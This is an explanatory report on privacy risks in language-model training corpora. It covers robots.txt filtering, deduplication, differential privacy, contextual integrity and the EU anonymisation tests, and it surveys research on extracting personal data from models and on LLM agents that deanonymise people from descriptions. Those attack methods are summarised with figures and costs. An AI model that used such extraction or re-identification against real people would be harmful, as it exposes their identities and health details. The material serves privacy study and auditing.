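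The Apertus team applied website owners' objections to AI crawlers retroactively. An owner can post a robots.txt file listing which crawlers may visit, but most corpus builders follow the version in force on the day of the crawl, if they follow it at all. The Apertus team ranked web domains by how much text they contributed, took the top million for English and the top million for other languages, and downloaded each one's robots.txt as it stood in January 2025. If the file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted that domain's pages from every crawl back to 2013. This removed about 8 per cent of their English tokens and 4 per cent of their tokens in other languages.

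This gives Marta little control, because whoever runs the forum decides. The team did not check forums too small to make the top million. If a forum has closed, there is no file to download, and the team's rule was to keep the text. A patients' forum that shut down in 2019 would therefore stay in the corpus, with nobody left who could object.

The team also trained Apertus with a method called Goldfish loss. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict every token. Goldfish loss skips about one in fifty, or about 0.3 trillion of Apertus's 15 trillion. When the model later generates a passage from its training data, it is less likely to get the skipped tokens right, and an error there tends to cause errors in the rest of the passage. If the skipped tokens were chosen at random, the model would learn from a second copy of a passage what it had skipped in the first. The software therefore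 chooses them based on the preceding 50 tokens, so identical copies of a passage have identical gaps.

To test this, the researchers planted passages from old books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. They then prompted the model with the start of each passage and compared its continuation with the original. On average, the overlap was no higher than for books the model had never seen. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model reproduced 22 closely, all from works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. These works also appear all over the web with slightly different line breaks, and one changed token among the preceding 50 is enough to change which tokens are masked.

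That weakness matters more for personal data than for Shakespeare. If Marta's forum prints a signature with her address under every message, the text before it differs each time, so the gaps fall in different places and the model eventually learns every token of the address. Even a single copy of a ten-token address has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no gap. The Apertus test used continuations of 500 tokens, so it doesn't measure how well the method protects short strings.

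### Removing repeated text

Deduplication is meant to reduce repetition. Kandpal and colleagues found in 2022 that memorisation rises much faster than the number of copies, so removing nine of ten copies of a person's data should reduce the privacy risk to that person by much more than a factor of ten.

Exact matching is the simpler method. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each piece of text and discards any piece whose hash it has already seen. Soldaini and colleagues applied this to Dolma in three rounds. Matching web addresses removed 53.2 per cent of documents, matching whole documents removed 14.9 per cent of the remaining documents, and matching paragraphs removed 18.7 per cent of paragraphs.

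Exact matching misses copies of an article that differ only by a date or an advertisement. Developers find these with MinHash, which treats each document as the set of its overlapping five-word sequences. The similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear in either. Calculating this for every pair of documents would take too long, so MinHash runs each set through many hash functions and keeps only the smallest value from each. For any one hash function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value equals their similarity, so the share of matching values estimates this similarity. WanJuan-CC's developers used 128 hash functions. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes using 9,000, because lighter settings such as the Pile's 10 removed fewer duplicates and produced worse models.

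A phone number can survive deduplication. Take two forum pages of 500 words each that have only Marta's eight-word signature in common. Each page contains 496 five-word sequences, four of them from the signature, so the pages share 4 of 988 distinct sequences. That similarity of 0.4 per cent is too low for any developer to treat them as duplicates. The RefinedWeb team also removed long identical passages from otherwise different documents, but this method needs a minimum length, or it would delete every common phrase. If the minimum is 50 tokens, a phone number is well below it.

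Dolma's paragraph matching would catch the signature if it always appeared on its own line, because the software treats any text that ends in a line break as a paragraph. It would miss the same number if one message introduced it with "ring me on" and another with "my number is". The smallest unit Soldaini and colleagues removed was a paragraph, or a whole post in the Reddit data.

Many developers also leave in duplicates that they could easily find. Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly, and FineWeb's makers removed duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. A page that stayed online for 25 crawls could therefore appear 25 times. According to *LLM360 K2* (2025), they suspected that deduplicating across all the crawls removes too many good documents, because people repost good articles. Their method produces better models, but it also leaves more copies of any personal data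 that stays online for years.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one record, whatever the record contains. Unlike the methods so far, it doesn't depend on first finding items such as names or duplicates.

The usual way to train with noise is to work out separately how each example in a batch would change the weights, shrink any change above a fixed size, add the changes together, and then add random noise. No single example can then have much effect, and the noise hides most of the effect it does have.

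The formal definition compares two corpora, D₁ and D₂, that are identical except for one record. Let A be the training procedure and S any set of possible outcomes, such as "the model gives Marta's email address in reply to this question". Training is differentially private if, for every such pair and every S,

P(A(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D₂) is in S) + δ

Here e is about 2.718, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. When ε is close to zero, the outcome is almost equally likely with or without the record. Ignoring δ, when ε is 2, including the record can make an outcome at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely.

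The guarantee weakens quickly if several records concern the same person. Removing one record about Marta from the corpus can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε, so removing *k* of them, one at a time, can change it by a factor of up to e^(kε). A guarantee of ε for one record is therefore only a guarantee of *k*ε for a group of *k* records.

Suppose a model trained without any of Marta's records would give her address with a probability of one in a billion, perhaps by a lucky guess. With ε at 2, the guarantee allows the following.

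| Records about Marta | ε for all of them | Largest possible increase | Highest possible chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 7 in a billion |
| 7 | 14 | 1.2 million times | 1 in 830 |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | about 1 in 2 |
| 50 | 100 | a 44-digit number | no limit |

The table leaves out δ, which also grows with the number of records. With 50 records, the guarantee no longer rules anything out, so the model could reveal the address, though it won't necessarily do so. To keep ε at 2 for all 50 records together, the developer would have to train with an ε of 0.04 per record, which requires far more noise.

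In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the secret is a company's confidential figure rather than a fact about a person. If the company's emails mention the figure repeatedly, removing any one email barely changes the trained model, so a differentially private model can still learn the figure.

### VaultGemma

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues at Google (2025) trained a language model with one billion weights from scratch under differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. They described it as the largest openly released model trained this way.

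Its unit of protection is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so a sequence doesn't correspond to a document or a person. This sometimes gives a person more protection. If Marta's signature appears twenty times on one short forum page, all twenty copies may fall into a single sequence and count as one record. But the team sampled some documents up to seven times, and each repeat counts as a separate record under the guarantee. A single post sampled seven times would be in the second row of the table.

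In the model's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but if many sequences contain it, the model will generally be able to provide it. They add that protecting each user would be better where the data clearly belongs to particular users. Web text, however, is not labelled by user. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi showed the limit for repeated text in practice by getting VaultGemma to reproduce some strings that are repeated in the Pile.

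The protection makes the model much less capable. The team compared it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without the protection, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test (per cent correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the likeliest continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

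Sinha and McKenna put VaultGemma about five years behind ordinary models. Noise may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma uses the data and older design of Gemma 2. Still, one would expect this trivia score from the guarantee. Many trivia answers appear in only a few places on the web, and a training method that hides what is in one sequence hides obscure facts as well as phone numbers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports a similar loss in text that the models generated. On science topics, VaultGemma's average score for factual accuracy was 39.5 per cent, against 50.4 for Gemma 3 1B.

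Li, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-PBE*, consider it feasible to add noise only during fine-tuning, whereas retraining a whole model with differential privacy takes "massive computing resources". Noise added at this stage protects only the fine-tuning data. Sinha and colleagues point out that the model may already have memorised personal data during pretraining, and later noise doesn't erase it.

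### Why a limit on influence is not a deletion

In the best case, Marta's data forms exactly one record and the developer trained with an ε of 2. If she then asks for deletion, the developer could reasonably describe the risk to her by saying that her record had hardly any effect on the model. But the record was still used in training, and it can make some outcomes up to 7.4 times as likely as they would be without it. Retraining without the record would remove its effect entirely.

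The developer also could not have set ε to zero in advance. If ε and δ are both zero, removing one record can't change the probability of any outcome, and by the group rule, neither can removing any number of records, up to the whole corpus. The probability of each possible model would then be the same whatever the corpus contained, so the model would have learned nothing from it. A model trained with differential privacy can learn from its corpus only if ε or δ is above zero, which allows individual records to influence it.

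The guarantee also doesn't change the corpus. Marta's post is still in the developer's files when she asks for its removal, and the developer will train the next model on it unless someone takes it out.

A regulator might still accept a small enough ε as a reason not to retrain. The developer would then have to show that Marta's data amounted to one record, or very few, which means searching the corpus for everything about her. Deleting her data would require the same search.

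## Text that identifies a person without naming them

Suppose a developer had a perfect detector for names and numbers, one that found all of them in the corpus and raised no false alarms. The masked corpus would still contain personal data, because a description can fit just one person. Marta's post might look like this afterwards:

> I'm NAME. Last autumn I started as the school librarian in a small harbour town. I got my MS diagnosis the week after our ferry terminal burned down, and today my legs went numb in the library again. My brother has MS too. Write to me at EMAIL.

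The table shows how quickly the details narrow the field, using invented figures for a country of ten million people.

| Detail in the post | Share of the remaining people it fits | People who still fit |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the country | All | 10,000,000 |
| Works as a school librarian | 1 in 5,000 | 2,000 |
| Lives in a small harbour town | 1 in 50 | 40 |
| Started the job last autumn | 1 in 10 | 4 |
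| The town's ferry terminal burned down | 1 in 40 | 0.1 |

Since Marta certainly fits, the 0.1 means there is about a one in ten chance that anyone else does. Multiplying the shares assumes that the details are unrelated, which is never quite true, but the job and the fire alone would cut the number of people who fit to about one.

The local newspaper has named Marta as the librarian and would surely have reported the fire, so a reader can identify her from those two details without knowing her diagnosis. The reader then learns from the post that she and her brother have multiple sclerosis. Combinations of details can also identify people in databases. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites Latanya Sweeney's estimate that postcode, date of birth and sex together single out 87 per cent of the US population.

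The developer could extend the detector to jobs, towns and events, but the detector would then have to judge each detail by the others around it. For example, the fire helps to identify Marta only because the same post mentions her job, whereas a newspaper report can mention the fire without identifying anyone.

### Who said it, to whom and where

In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022), Brown, Lee and colleagues argue that adding more categories would not fully solve this problem. Masking works only if developers can specify in advance what private information looks like. They can do this for a phone number written in digits, but the privacy of most of what people tell each other depends on who said it, to whom and in what setting.

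The argument draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. People's expectations about a piece of information depend on whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which the sender passes it on. Changing any one of these can turn an ordinary disclosure into a violation. Marta can tell other patients about her numb legs without breaching her own privacy. If one of those patients repeats it to Marta's headmaster, the same words may violate her privacy because the recipient has changed.

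In the paper's main example, Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. A filter that deletes everything Alice wrote leaves both of Bob's messages in place. His question about custody is especially hard to catch because it never mentions the divorce, which a reader has to infer from knowing why people ask about custody.

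A scraper saves the words and the web address, but not whether Marta thought she was writing only to fellow patients or whether her brother had agreed to be mentioned. Brown and colleagues point out that the relevant context may be missing from the text altogether, in which case even a person could not make the judgment. A better model would not solve this problem, because it can't use information that the scraper never collected. Brown and colleagues' claim that existing software can't understand context has held up less well, since the rewriting model that Jiang and colleagues tested could already tell a company's current chief executive from its incoming one.

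### Text that was already public

A developer might reply that the web corpus contains only what people have already disclosed. Marta, for example, posted publicly under her own name.

Brown and colleagues argue that "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". Some online text comes from leaks or from people who publish someone else's details to harm them. Some people make a post public by mistake. Others delete what they wrote, but a model trained on the earlier version acts as an archive of it.

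The reply does not work at all for Marta's brother, who disclosed nothing. It is stronger for Marta, because a neighbour who found her signed post could have learned of her illness without a language model. But she deleted the post that autumn, and training on the archived copy overrides that decision.

The hardest cases are people who post under a pseudonym. They have published their story but not their identity, and they rely on the two being hard to connect. If connecting them becomes easy, these people lose a protection they had when they posted. So whether the developer's reply holds for them is partly an empirical question.

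Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train only on text whose authors meant it for the public. They concede that such text is hard to separate from the rest. This restriction would also rule out most forums, including many posts whose authors would not mind their being used for training.

### What remains after masking

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic study of what language models can infer about people from their ordinary posts. They collected the comments of 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, income and location. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, matched 85.5 per cent of the labels. In the paper's example, a commuter complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where hook turns are common.

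The researchers then masked the comments with a commercial Microsoft tool that looks for places, people, organisations, dates and numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86 to 55 per cent. Masking worked best when people had stated an attribute outright. Accuracy fell from 85.0 to 43.9 per cent on the easiest labels, but only from 69.2 to 61.5 per cent on the hardest. The last figures are rough because there were fewer than two dozen of the hardest labels. The labels were the researchers' own judgments, which nobody checked with the users.

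Knowing that someone lives in Melbourne fills in one row of a table like the one above, but does not identify them. In *A False Sense of Privacy*, Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested whether someone who already knows a little about a person can find that person's record in a cleaned collection. They used patient descriptions from medical exam questions. For each patient, they picked three facts at random, reworded them, and used a search program to find the cleaned record that matched best. A language model then judged how much of the original description that record revealed. To measure how useful the cleaned descriptions still were, they had the same model answer the exam questions from them.

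| Treatment of the descriptions | Matched to the right record (per cent) | Information still available (per cent) | Exam questions answered correctly (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 85 | 69 |
| Microsoft's tool for removing personal data | 79 | 74 | 67 |
| Repeated rewriting by GPT-4o | 54 | 47 | 62 |
| Artificial records from a model trained on the originals | – | 48 | 61 |
| The same, with differential privacy (ε of 3) | – | 8 | 41 |
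| Description deleted | – | – | 44 |

Microsoft's tool made little difference. The often-quoted result is that 74 per cent of the information survived it, but the same measure gives 85 per cent for untouched records (first row). Differential privacy removed nearly all of the information, but the model then answered fewer questions correctly than it did with no patient description.

The test gives the attacker three facts from the record itself and the knowledge that the person is in the collection. A stranger would have neither, but colleagues and relatives often know that much. Xin and colleagues also ran the test on real chatbot conversations. After Microsoft's tool had cleaned them, the search program still found the right conversation 82 per cent of the time.

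### From a description to a name

In 2026 several groups showed that language models with web search, known as agents, can often identify a person from a description. Lermen and colleagues studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The researchers summarised each user's posts, removed names, usernames and links, and asked an agent to identify the person. The agent named 226 people (67 per cent) correctly and 25 wrongly, and declined to answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, and the researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours.

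In a larger test, they searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 per cent of accepted matches were correct, their method found 45.1 per cent of the people. An older statistical technique, adapted from an attack on Netflix ratings, found 0.1 per cent.

People who have written more are much easier to identify. In another test, the researchers divided Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match the users across them. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets, and 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

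Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden. A more realistic test uses interviews that the AI company Anthropic partly redacted before publishing. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, an earlier study, identified the scientists in 6 of 24 interviews. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified 9 of 33 scientists who had described their past research. Both counts depend on the researchers' own checks, because there is no public list of participants.

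For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people, so they knew whom each one described. Each interview contains about 800 words of answers. The five best of fifteen model set-ups each named between 47.0 and 48.3 per cent of the people.

With web search switched off, three open-weight models named between 15 and 28 per cent of the people, so they could only have relied on what they had learned in training. A developer who masks Marta's post but trains on the newspaper article that names her may therefore produce a model that can connect the two without searching the web.

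The agents' confidence ratings also often indicated which answers were correct. Across six of the set-ups, 18 to 45 per cent of all the names they proposed were right, compared with 89 to 97 per cent of the names they marked as high-confidence. Someone running such a search on thousands of people could keep only the high-confidence names and have a fairly reliable list.

Masking named entities gave little protection. Wen and Li masked the entities in a sample of interviews that the agents had identified, and 85.3 per cent of them were still identified by at least one agent. A typical agent's rate would be lower, because this figure counts a success by any agent.

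These success rates would be much lower for a random forum post, because Wen and Li built their interviews around people with public web pages. When they searched all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent. The true figure may be higher, since they could not confirm the rest. Even a few per cent of the people in a web corpus would be a very large number.

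Companies that run the models could instruct them to refuse to identify people. Wen and Li found that a privacy instruction lowered accuracy from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent in one set of tests. However, in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had already found it. Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably detect when models are used this way, because each step looks like ordinary summarising or searching.

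### Rewriting the details

A language model can also rewrite a text to make its author harder to find. Albanese and colleagues used a narrower method, and measured success by whether the model had replaced listed items such as names, order numbers and postcodes. Their score of 99 per cent does not measure whether other details, such as a librarian and a fire, could still identify someone.

The rewriting method in the table from Xin and colleagues repeatedly prompts a model to infer personal attributes from the text, then to change whatever supported the guess. It covers eight attributes, such as age, occupation and location, but an unusual event may not fall under any of them.

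*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) extended this with a system called AURA. It uses a model with web search to find which details could identify the person, then rewrites only the passages that contain them. It generates several versions and favors the one that reveals least. The researchers used three models as attackers to test it on 53 of Anthropic's interviews in which agents had already identified the speaker or narrowed the search to a few people.

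| Treatment | Interviewees identified, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 |
| Repeated rewriting for eight attributes | 10 to 12 |
| AURA | 0 to 7 |

AURA also kept 72 to 76 per cent of the details that a researcher analysing the interviews would want. Rewriting is much better than removing names. The sample is small, though, and even if none of 53 attempts identified anyone, the true rate could still be around 5 per cent.

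Rewritten this way, Marta's post might read, "I work in education near the coast. I got an MS diagnosis this year, and today my legs went numb at work again. A relative has it too." If one person in 20 works in education and one in four lives near the coast, 125,000 people in the invented country match both details. A model could still learn from the post that multiple sclerosis can cause numbness in the legs.

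Nobody has shown that this is practical for a web corpus. A single pass over Dolma with a large language model would take one machine centuries at the speeds reported earlier, and AURA makes several passes and also searches the web. The same treatment would also ruin a newspaper report about the fire, because the place and the event are the facts a model should learn from it. The developer would need a way to tell the two kinds of page apart.

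### Three European tests for anonymous data

The General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous data, so if masking made a corpus anonymous, nobody would have a right under the regulation to have their text deleted from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains how to decide whether data is anonymous in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The Board adopted the draft in July, and its wording may still change. According to *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, the public consultation ran until 30 October and the final version will replace an opinion from 2014.

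Under the draft, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, which doesn't require a name. In one of the Board's examples, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one is doing both.

The draft sets three tests, and Marta's masked post fails them all.

| Test | When data passes | Marta's masked post |
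|---|---|---|
| No Record Isolation | It contains no unique combination of details about one person | Her job, her town and the fire fit only her |
| No Linkage | Nobody can join it to other information about the same person | The newspaper names the school librarian |
| No Inference | Nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from it | A reader can conclude that Marta has multiple sclerosis |

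A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. To be meaningful, it must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and it must depend on the data rather than on general knowledge. If a medical article reports that the disease is more common among patients' siblings, a reader might guess that Marta's brother has a raised risk, but that guess would not make the article personal data. The EDPB suggests checking whether the conclusion still follows after removing the person's record. Without Marta's post and the replies that quote it, nobody could conclude that the librarian is ill.

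Data that passes all three tests can safely count as anonymous, but data that fails one may still be anonymous and needs further analysis. This matters for free text, because almost any post of a few sentences contains a unique combination of details. Someone who mentions a bad cold and a broken kettle may be the only person in the corpus to do so, yet no reader could work out who it is. Marta's case needs little further analysis, because anyone can link her post to a page that gives her name, and the Board treats data as personal when a link leads to a direct identifier.

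The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, though not necessarily zero, given the means someone is reasonably likely to use, what they cost and how long they take. The Board expects AI agents to make re-identification cheaper and faster. A developer would struggle to argue that re-identifying someone takes disproportionate effort when Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 per person.

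The Board cautions against relying on a lack of motivation to identify someone, because it is hard to demonstrate and can change. That caution applies to a developer who argues that nobody has any reason to look for a librarian among billions of documents. The Board also lists friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people a developer may have to consider. Marta's headmaster would recognise her from the post without searching.

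The answer can differ between holders of the same data. A company that keeps its corpus private may have to consider fewer people who might try to identify someone than one that publishes it, as was done with Dolma. The reliability of the attack also matters. In another of the Board's examples, someone infers the salaries of all of a company's employees but is right about only one and cannot tell which. The Board does not count this as identification. Wen and Li's finding is therefore important, because their agents' confidence often indicated which answers were right.

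The hardest requirement for a web corpus to meet is that the whole dataset counts as anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for everyone in it. If a corpus describes 100 million people and a very good filter leaves one in 10,000 of them identifiable, 10,000 people can still be identified, so the corpus is not anonymous.

The draft lets developers treat the anonymous part of a dataset differently only if they handle it separately from the rest, although Sidley reads it as allowing them to assess each record individually. To separate the anonymous part here, the developer would have to find the 10,000 people whom the filter missed. Until then, the regulation applies to the whole corpus, whatever the legal status of a model trained on it.

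## Testing a trained model for what the filter missed

After training on a filtered corpus, a developer can test the model by trying to extract personal data from it. The test needs a list of strings to look for, which is awkward to compile because the strings that matter are the ones the detector missed. A list compiled with the same detector will contain only strings the filter has already removed, so the model will look clean. The list has to come from another source, such as a slower detector run on part of the corpus, or people who read a sample of the filtered documents in full.

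### Running an audit

Suppose the readers find 300 email addresses that the filter missed, including Marta's. The developer first tests for discoverable memorisation by giving the model the text before each address and counting how many addresses it reproduces exactly. This is close to the worst case because a stranger is unlikely to have the text of a deleted post, although anyone who downloaded the archived crawl does.

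The developer also needs to know which addresses the model could output by accident. The model generates several million tokens from prompts unrelated to the people on the list, or from no prompt at all, and a program searches the output for the 300 addresses. A match here is more worrying because a user could come across Marta's address without knowing anything about her.

Both counts are hard to interpret without a comparison, because a model that never saw Marta's post might still complete "Marta Lindqvist, email:" with her first name, her surname and "@gmail.com", and for some people that will be correct. The developer needs a second list of similar addresses that the model never saw, for example from pages set aside before training, and tests both lists with the same prompts. If the model outputs 30 of the 300 addresses from its training text and 12 of 300 from the pages set aside, training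 on the addresses accounts for about 18 of the 30, or 6 per cent of the list. The developer can also get a comparison by giving the same prompts to a model trained on different text.

The developer should report that 6 per cent as a lower bound, because other prompts or repeated attempts may produce more addresses. Even if the model outputs none of the 300, the true rate could still be about 1 per cent. A filter with 98 per cent recall would miss 252,000 addresses in the Pile, and 1 per cent of those is about 2,500. The result holds only for the version tested, since further training can make a string extractable that wasn't before.

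### Extraction, reconstruction and inference

Such audits build on *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023), which defines three tests that differ in what the attacker knows. The researchers ran these tests on models trained with and without defences.

| Test | What the attacker has | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
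| Extraction | Access to the model | List personal data from the training text |
| Reconstruction | A training sentence with its personal data masked | Fill in one of the masks |
| Inference | The masked sentence and a list of candidates that includes the right one | Pick the right candidate |

For extraction, let C be the set of all distinct items of personal data in the training text, and let G be the attacker's list, which may be no longer than C. The attacker's success is the expected value of

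|C ∩ G| / |C|

which is the share of the real items that appear on the list. Success at reconstruction or inference is simply the probability of a correct answer. In Marta's case, an extraction attacker might come up with her email address and know nothing else about her. A reconstruction attacker would have "I'm [MASK], I have MS" and try to recover her name, which connects her to the illness.

Reconstruction is difficult because an ordinary language model predicts each token only from the text before it, and the most useful clue may come after the mask. Lukas and colleagues therefore had the model generate 64 candidates from the text before the mask, inserted each into the full passage, and chose the version to which the model gave the highest probability. On court cases, this recovered 18 per cent of names from one model, compared with 6 per cent for an earlier method that used only the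 text before the mask.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on three collections: cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and Yelp reviews of healthcare providers. For the extraction test, they generated about four million tokens from an empty prompt. They discarded any item that the original GPT-2 also produced, because the model could have learned it before fine-tuning. The table gives the results for a model with 774 million weights, fine-tuned on the court cases. Scrubbing here means replacing whatever two automatic taggers marked as personal data, and the noise provides differential privacy with an ε of 8.

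| Result (per cent) | No defence | Scrubbing | Noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training items extracted | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Generated items that were in the training text | 30 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Names reconstructed | 18 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct choices from 100 candidates | 70 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

The 1 per cent score with scrubbing is what random choice among 100 candidates would achieve, but the results may overstate how well scrubbing works, because the researchers used the same taggers to remove the personal data and to look for it afterwards. If the taggers missed an unusual surname in the training text, they would probably miss it in the model's output too, and the leak would not be counted. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite a separate evaluation in which a tagger found only 77 per cent of personal data when it had no hand-labelled examples to learn from. The zeros are therefore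 weak evidence about the items that scrubbing missed, and the researchers conclude that scrubbing cannot fully prevent leaks.

The results for noise are more reliable because the defence does not depend on the taggers. An ε of 8 is a weak guarantee, since including one record could make an outcome almost 3,000 times as likely, but in practice the noise cut extraction from 23 to 3 per cent. Models without a defence sometimes leaked items that occurred only once in the training text, but the researchers never saw this in models trained with noise. An attacker with a list of 100 candidates still did eight times better than chance.

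In a further test, the attacker tried to tell whether a given sentence had been in the training text. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.96 with no defence, 0.82 with scrubbing, and about 0.5 with scrubbing and noise combined. If a developer only masked Marta's name and address, someone who already had a copy of her post might therefore still be able to show that the developer had trained on it.

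Both defences made the model worse. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts unfamiliar text, rose from 9 to 14 with noise and to 16 with scrubbing.

These figures come from small models fine-tuned on small collections, whereas text from a web crawl enters a model during pretraining. Extraction rates also varied between collections. Without a defence, attacks on models of the same size extracted 7 per cent of the items in the Enron emails and 14 per cent of those in the reviews. Repetition may also have a different effect in pretraining. In the fine-tuned models, an item that occurred twice as often leaked about twice as often, a much smaller increase than Kandpal and colleagues found in models trained from scratch. Later researchers have tested pretrained models directly, allowed the attacker more attempts, and tried to separate memorised answers from lucky guesses.

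### Contact details from the Pile

Subramani and colleagues searched the Pile and confirmed by hand that 483 of the items they found were real email addresses, IP addresses or phone numbers. They then tested whether Pythia, a family of open models trained on the Pile, had memorised these items. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text preceding an item and checked whether the model's most probable continuation reproduced the item exactly.

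| Repeated exactly (per cent) | 160 million weights | 1.4 billion | 6.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 2.3 | 16.4 | 19.6 |
| IP addresses | 4.7 | 11.8 | 14.2 |
| Phone numbers without country code | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4.9 |

The largest model repeated 13.6 per cent of the 483 items and the smallest 2.7 per cent. Phone numbers were much harder to extract than email addresses, perhaps because a person's name and employer don't help predict the digits.

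Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile without filtering out personal data, so the results indicate how much a filter has to prevent rather than how much gets past one. They also aren't rates for the whole Pile, because the researchers sampled separately from five kinds of text, such as academic papers and dialogue.

Subramani and colleagues also gave partial credit. They divided the number of single-character edits needed to correct the model's answer by the length of the right answer, then subtracted the result from one. The largest model averaged 0.34 with only ten tokens of preceding text, and they regard this as evidence of severe risk. This average is hard to interpret because they did not score the models on strings the models had never seen. If the right answer is marta@gmail.com and the model outputs peter@gmail.com, the score is 0.67, although the two addresses belong to different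 people.

The exact matches allow a rough estimate of what imperfect filtering could leave in a model. If a filter missed 252,000 email addresses in the Pile and the model could repeat 19.6 per cent of them, someone who had the text preceding each address could recover about 49,000. The percentages in the table imply a sample of 214 addresses, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 36,000 to 63,000.

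The estimate also assumes that missed addresses are as easy to memorise as those in the sample, but they may be harder, since a filter is more likely to miss addresses in an unusual format. It assumes a model of Pythia's size and training, and it counts copies of addresses, not people. Most importantly, it treats every exact match as memorised, although the model could have produced some without having seen the address.

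### Asking more than once

*PII-Scope* (Nakka, Frikha and colleagues, 2024) tested how much more personal data repeated attempts extract from GPT-J, another model trained on the Pile, which includes the Enron emails.

An existing benchmark listed 3,333 people with their email addresses, but 30 domains covered almost 45 per cent of them. An attacker who knew one person's address at a company could easily work out a colleague's. Nakka and colleagues therefore kept only one person per domain and removed unclear names. They gave the attacker 64 people's details as background knowledge and tested on the remaining 308.

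| What the attacker has | Addresses found with the single most probable answer (per cent) | With 256 sampled answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the address | 21.5 | 39.0 |
| The person's name | 3.9 | 14.0 |

The left-hand column shows the result for the best prompt length or wording, while the 256 answers are spread over four lengths or wordings. The paper's headline claim that leakage can rise "up to fivefold" compares the 14.0 per cent with 2.6 per cent, the best result from one randomly sampled answer. Compared with the most probable answer, which an auditor would normally use, the increase is about three and a half times.

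Background knowledge also helped the attacker. By putting other people's names and addresses in the prompt as examples and trying 440 variations, the attacker found 23.4 per cent of the targets' addresses while knowing only the targets' names. An audit that tries just one wording could miss most of these addresses.

An attacker who gets 256 answers per person still has to work out which one is right. That protects Marta from someone who needs to know which address is hers, but does little to protect her from a spammer, who can write to all of them. The model also has 256 chances to be right by luck, so an auditor who increases the number of attempts has to do the same for addresses the model never saw.

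### Details that entered during fine-tuning

One way to rule out earlier exposure is to use invented personal details. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, extended medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer conversations with an assistant. In the added turns, the user might ask for help with an email to a doctor or for a nearby pharmacy, and the conversation would include a made-up name, city, email address or date of birth.

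The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about 7 billion weights, on these conversations, then tried to recover each person's details. Their search method, COVA, keeps candidate answers with unlikely beginnings for longer than usual, because a correct date or city may start with an improbable token. For cities and dates of birth, it also lowers the rank of answers that the model favours regardless of whom the question is about. The table shows, for the medical conversations, how often the right answer was among 50 candidates.

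| Detail sought | What the attacker knows | Before fine-tuning (per cent) | After (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | Name | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| City | Name | 11.1 | 15.7 |
| City | Record with personal data removed | 8.0 | 22.6 |
| Date of birth | Record with personal data removed | 0.0 | 2.6 |

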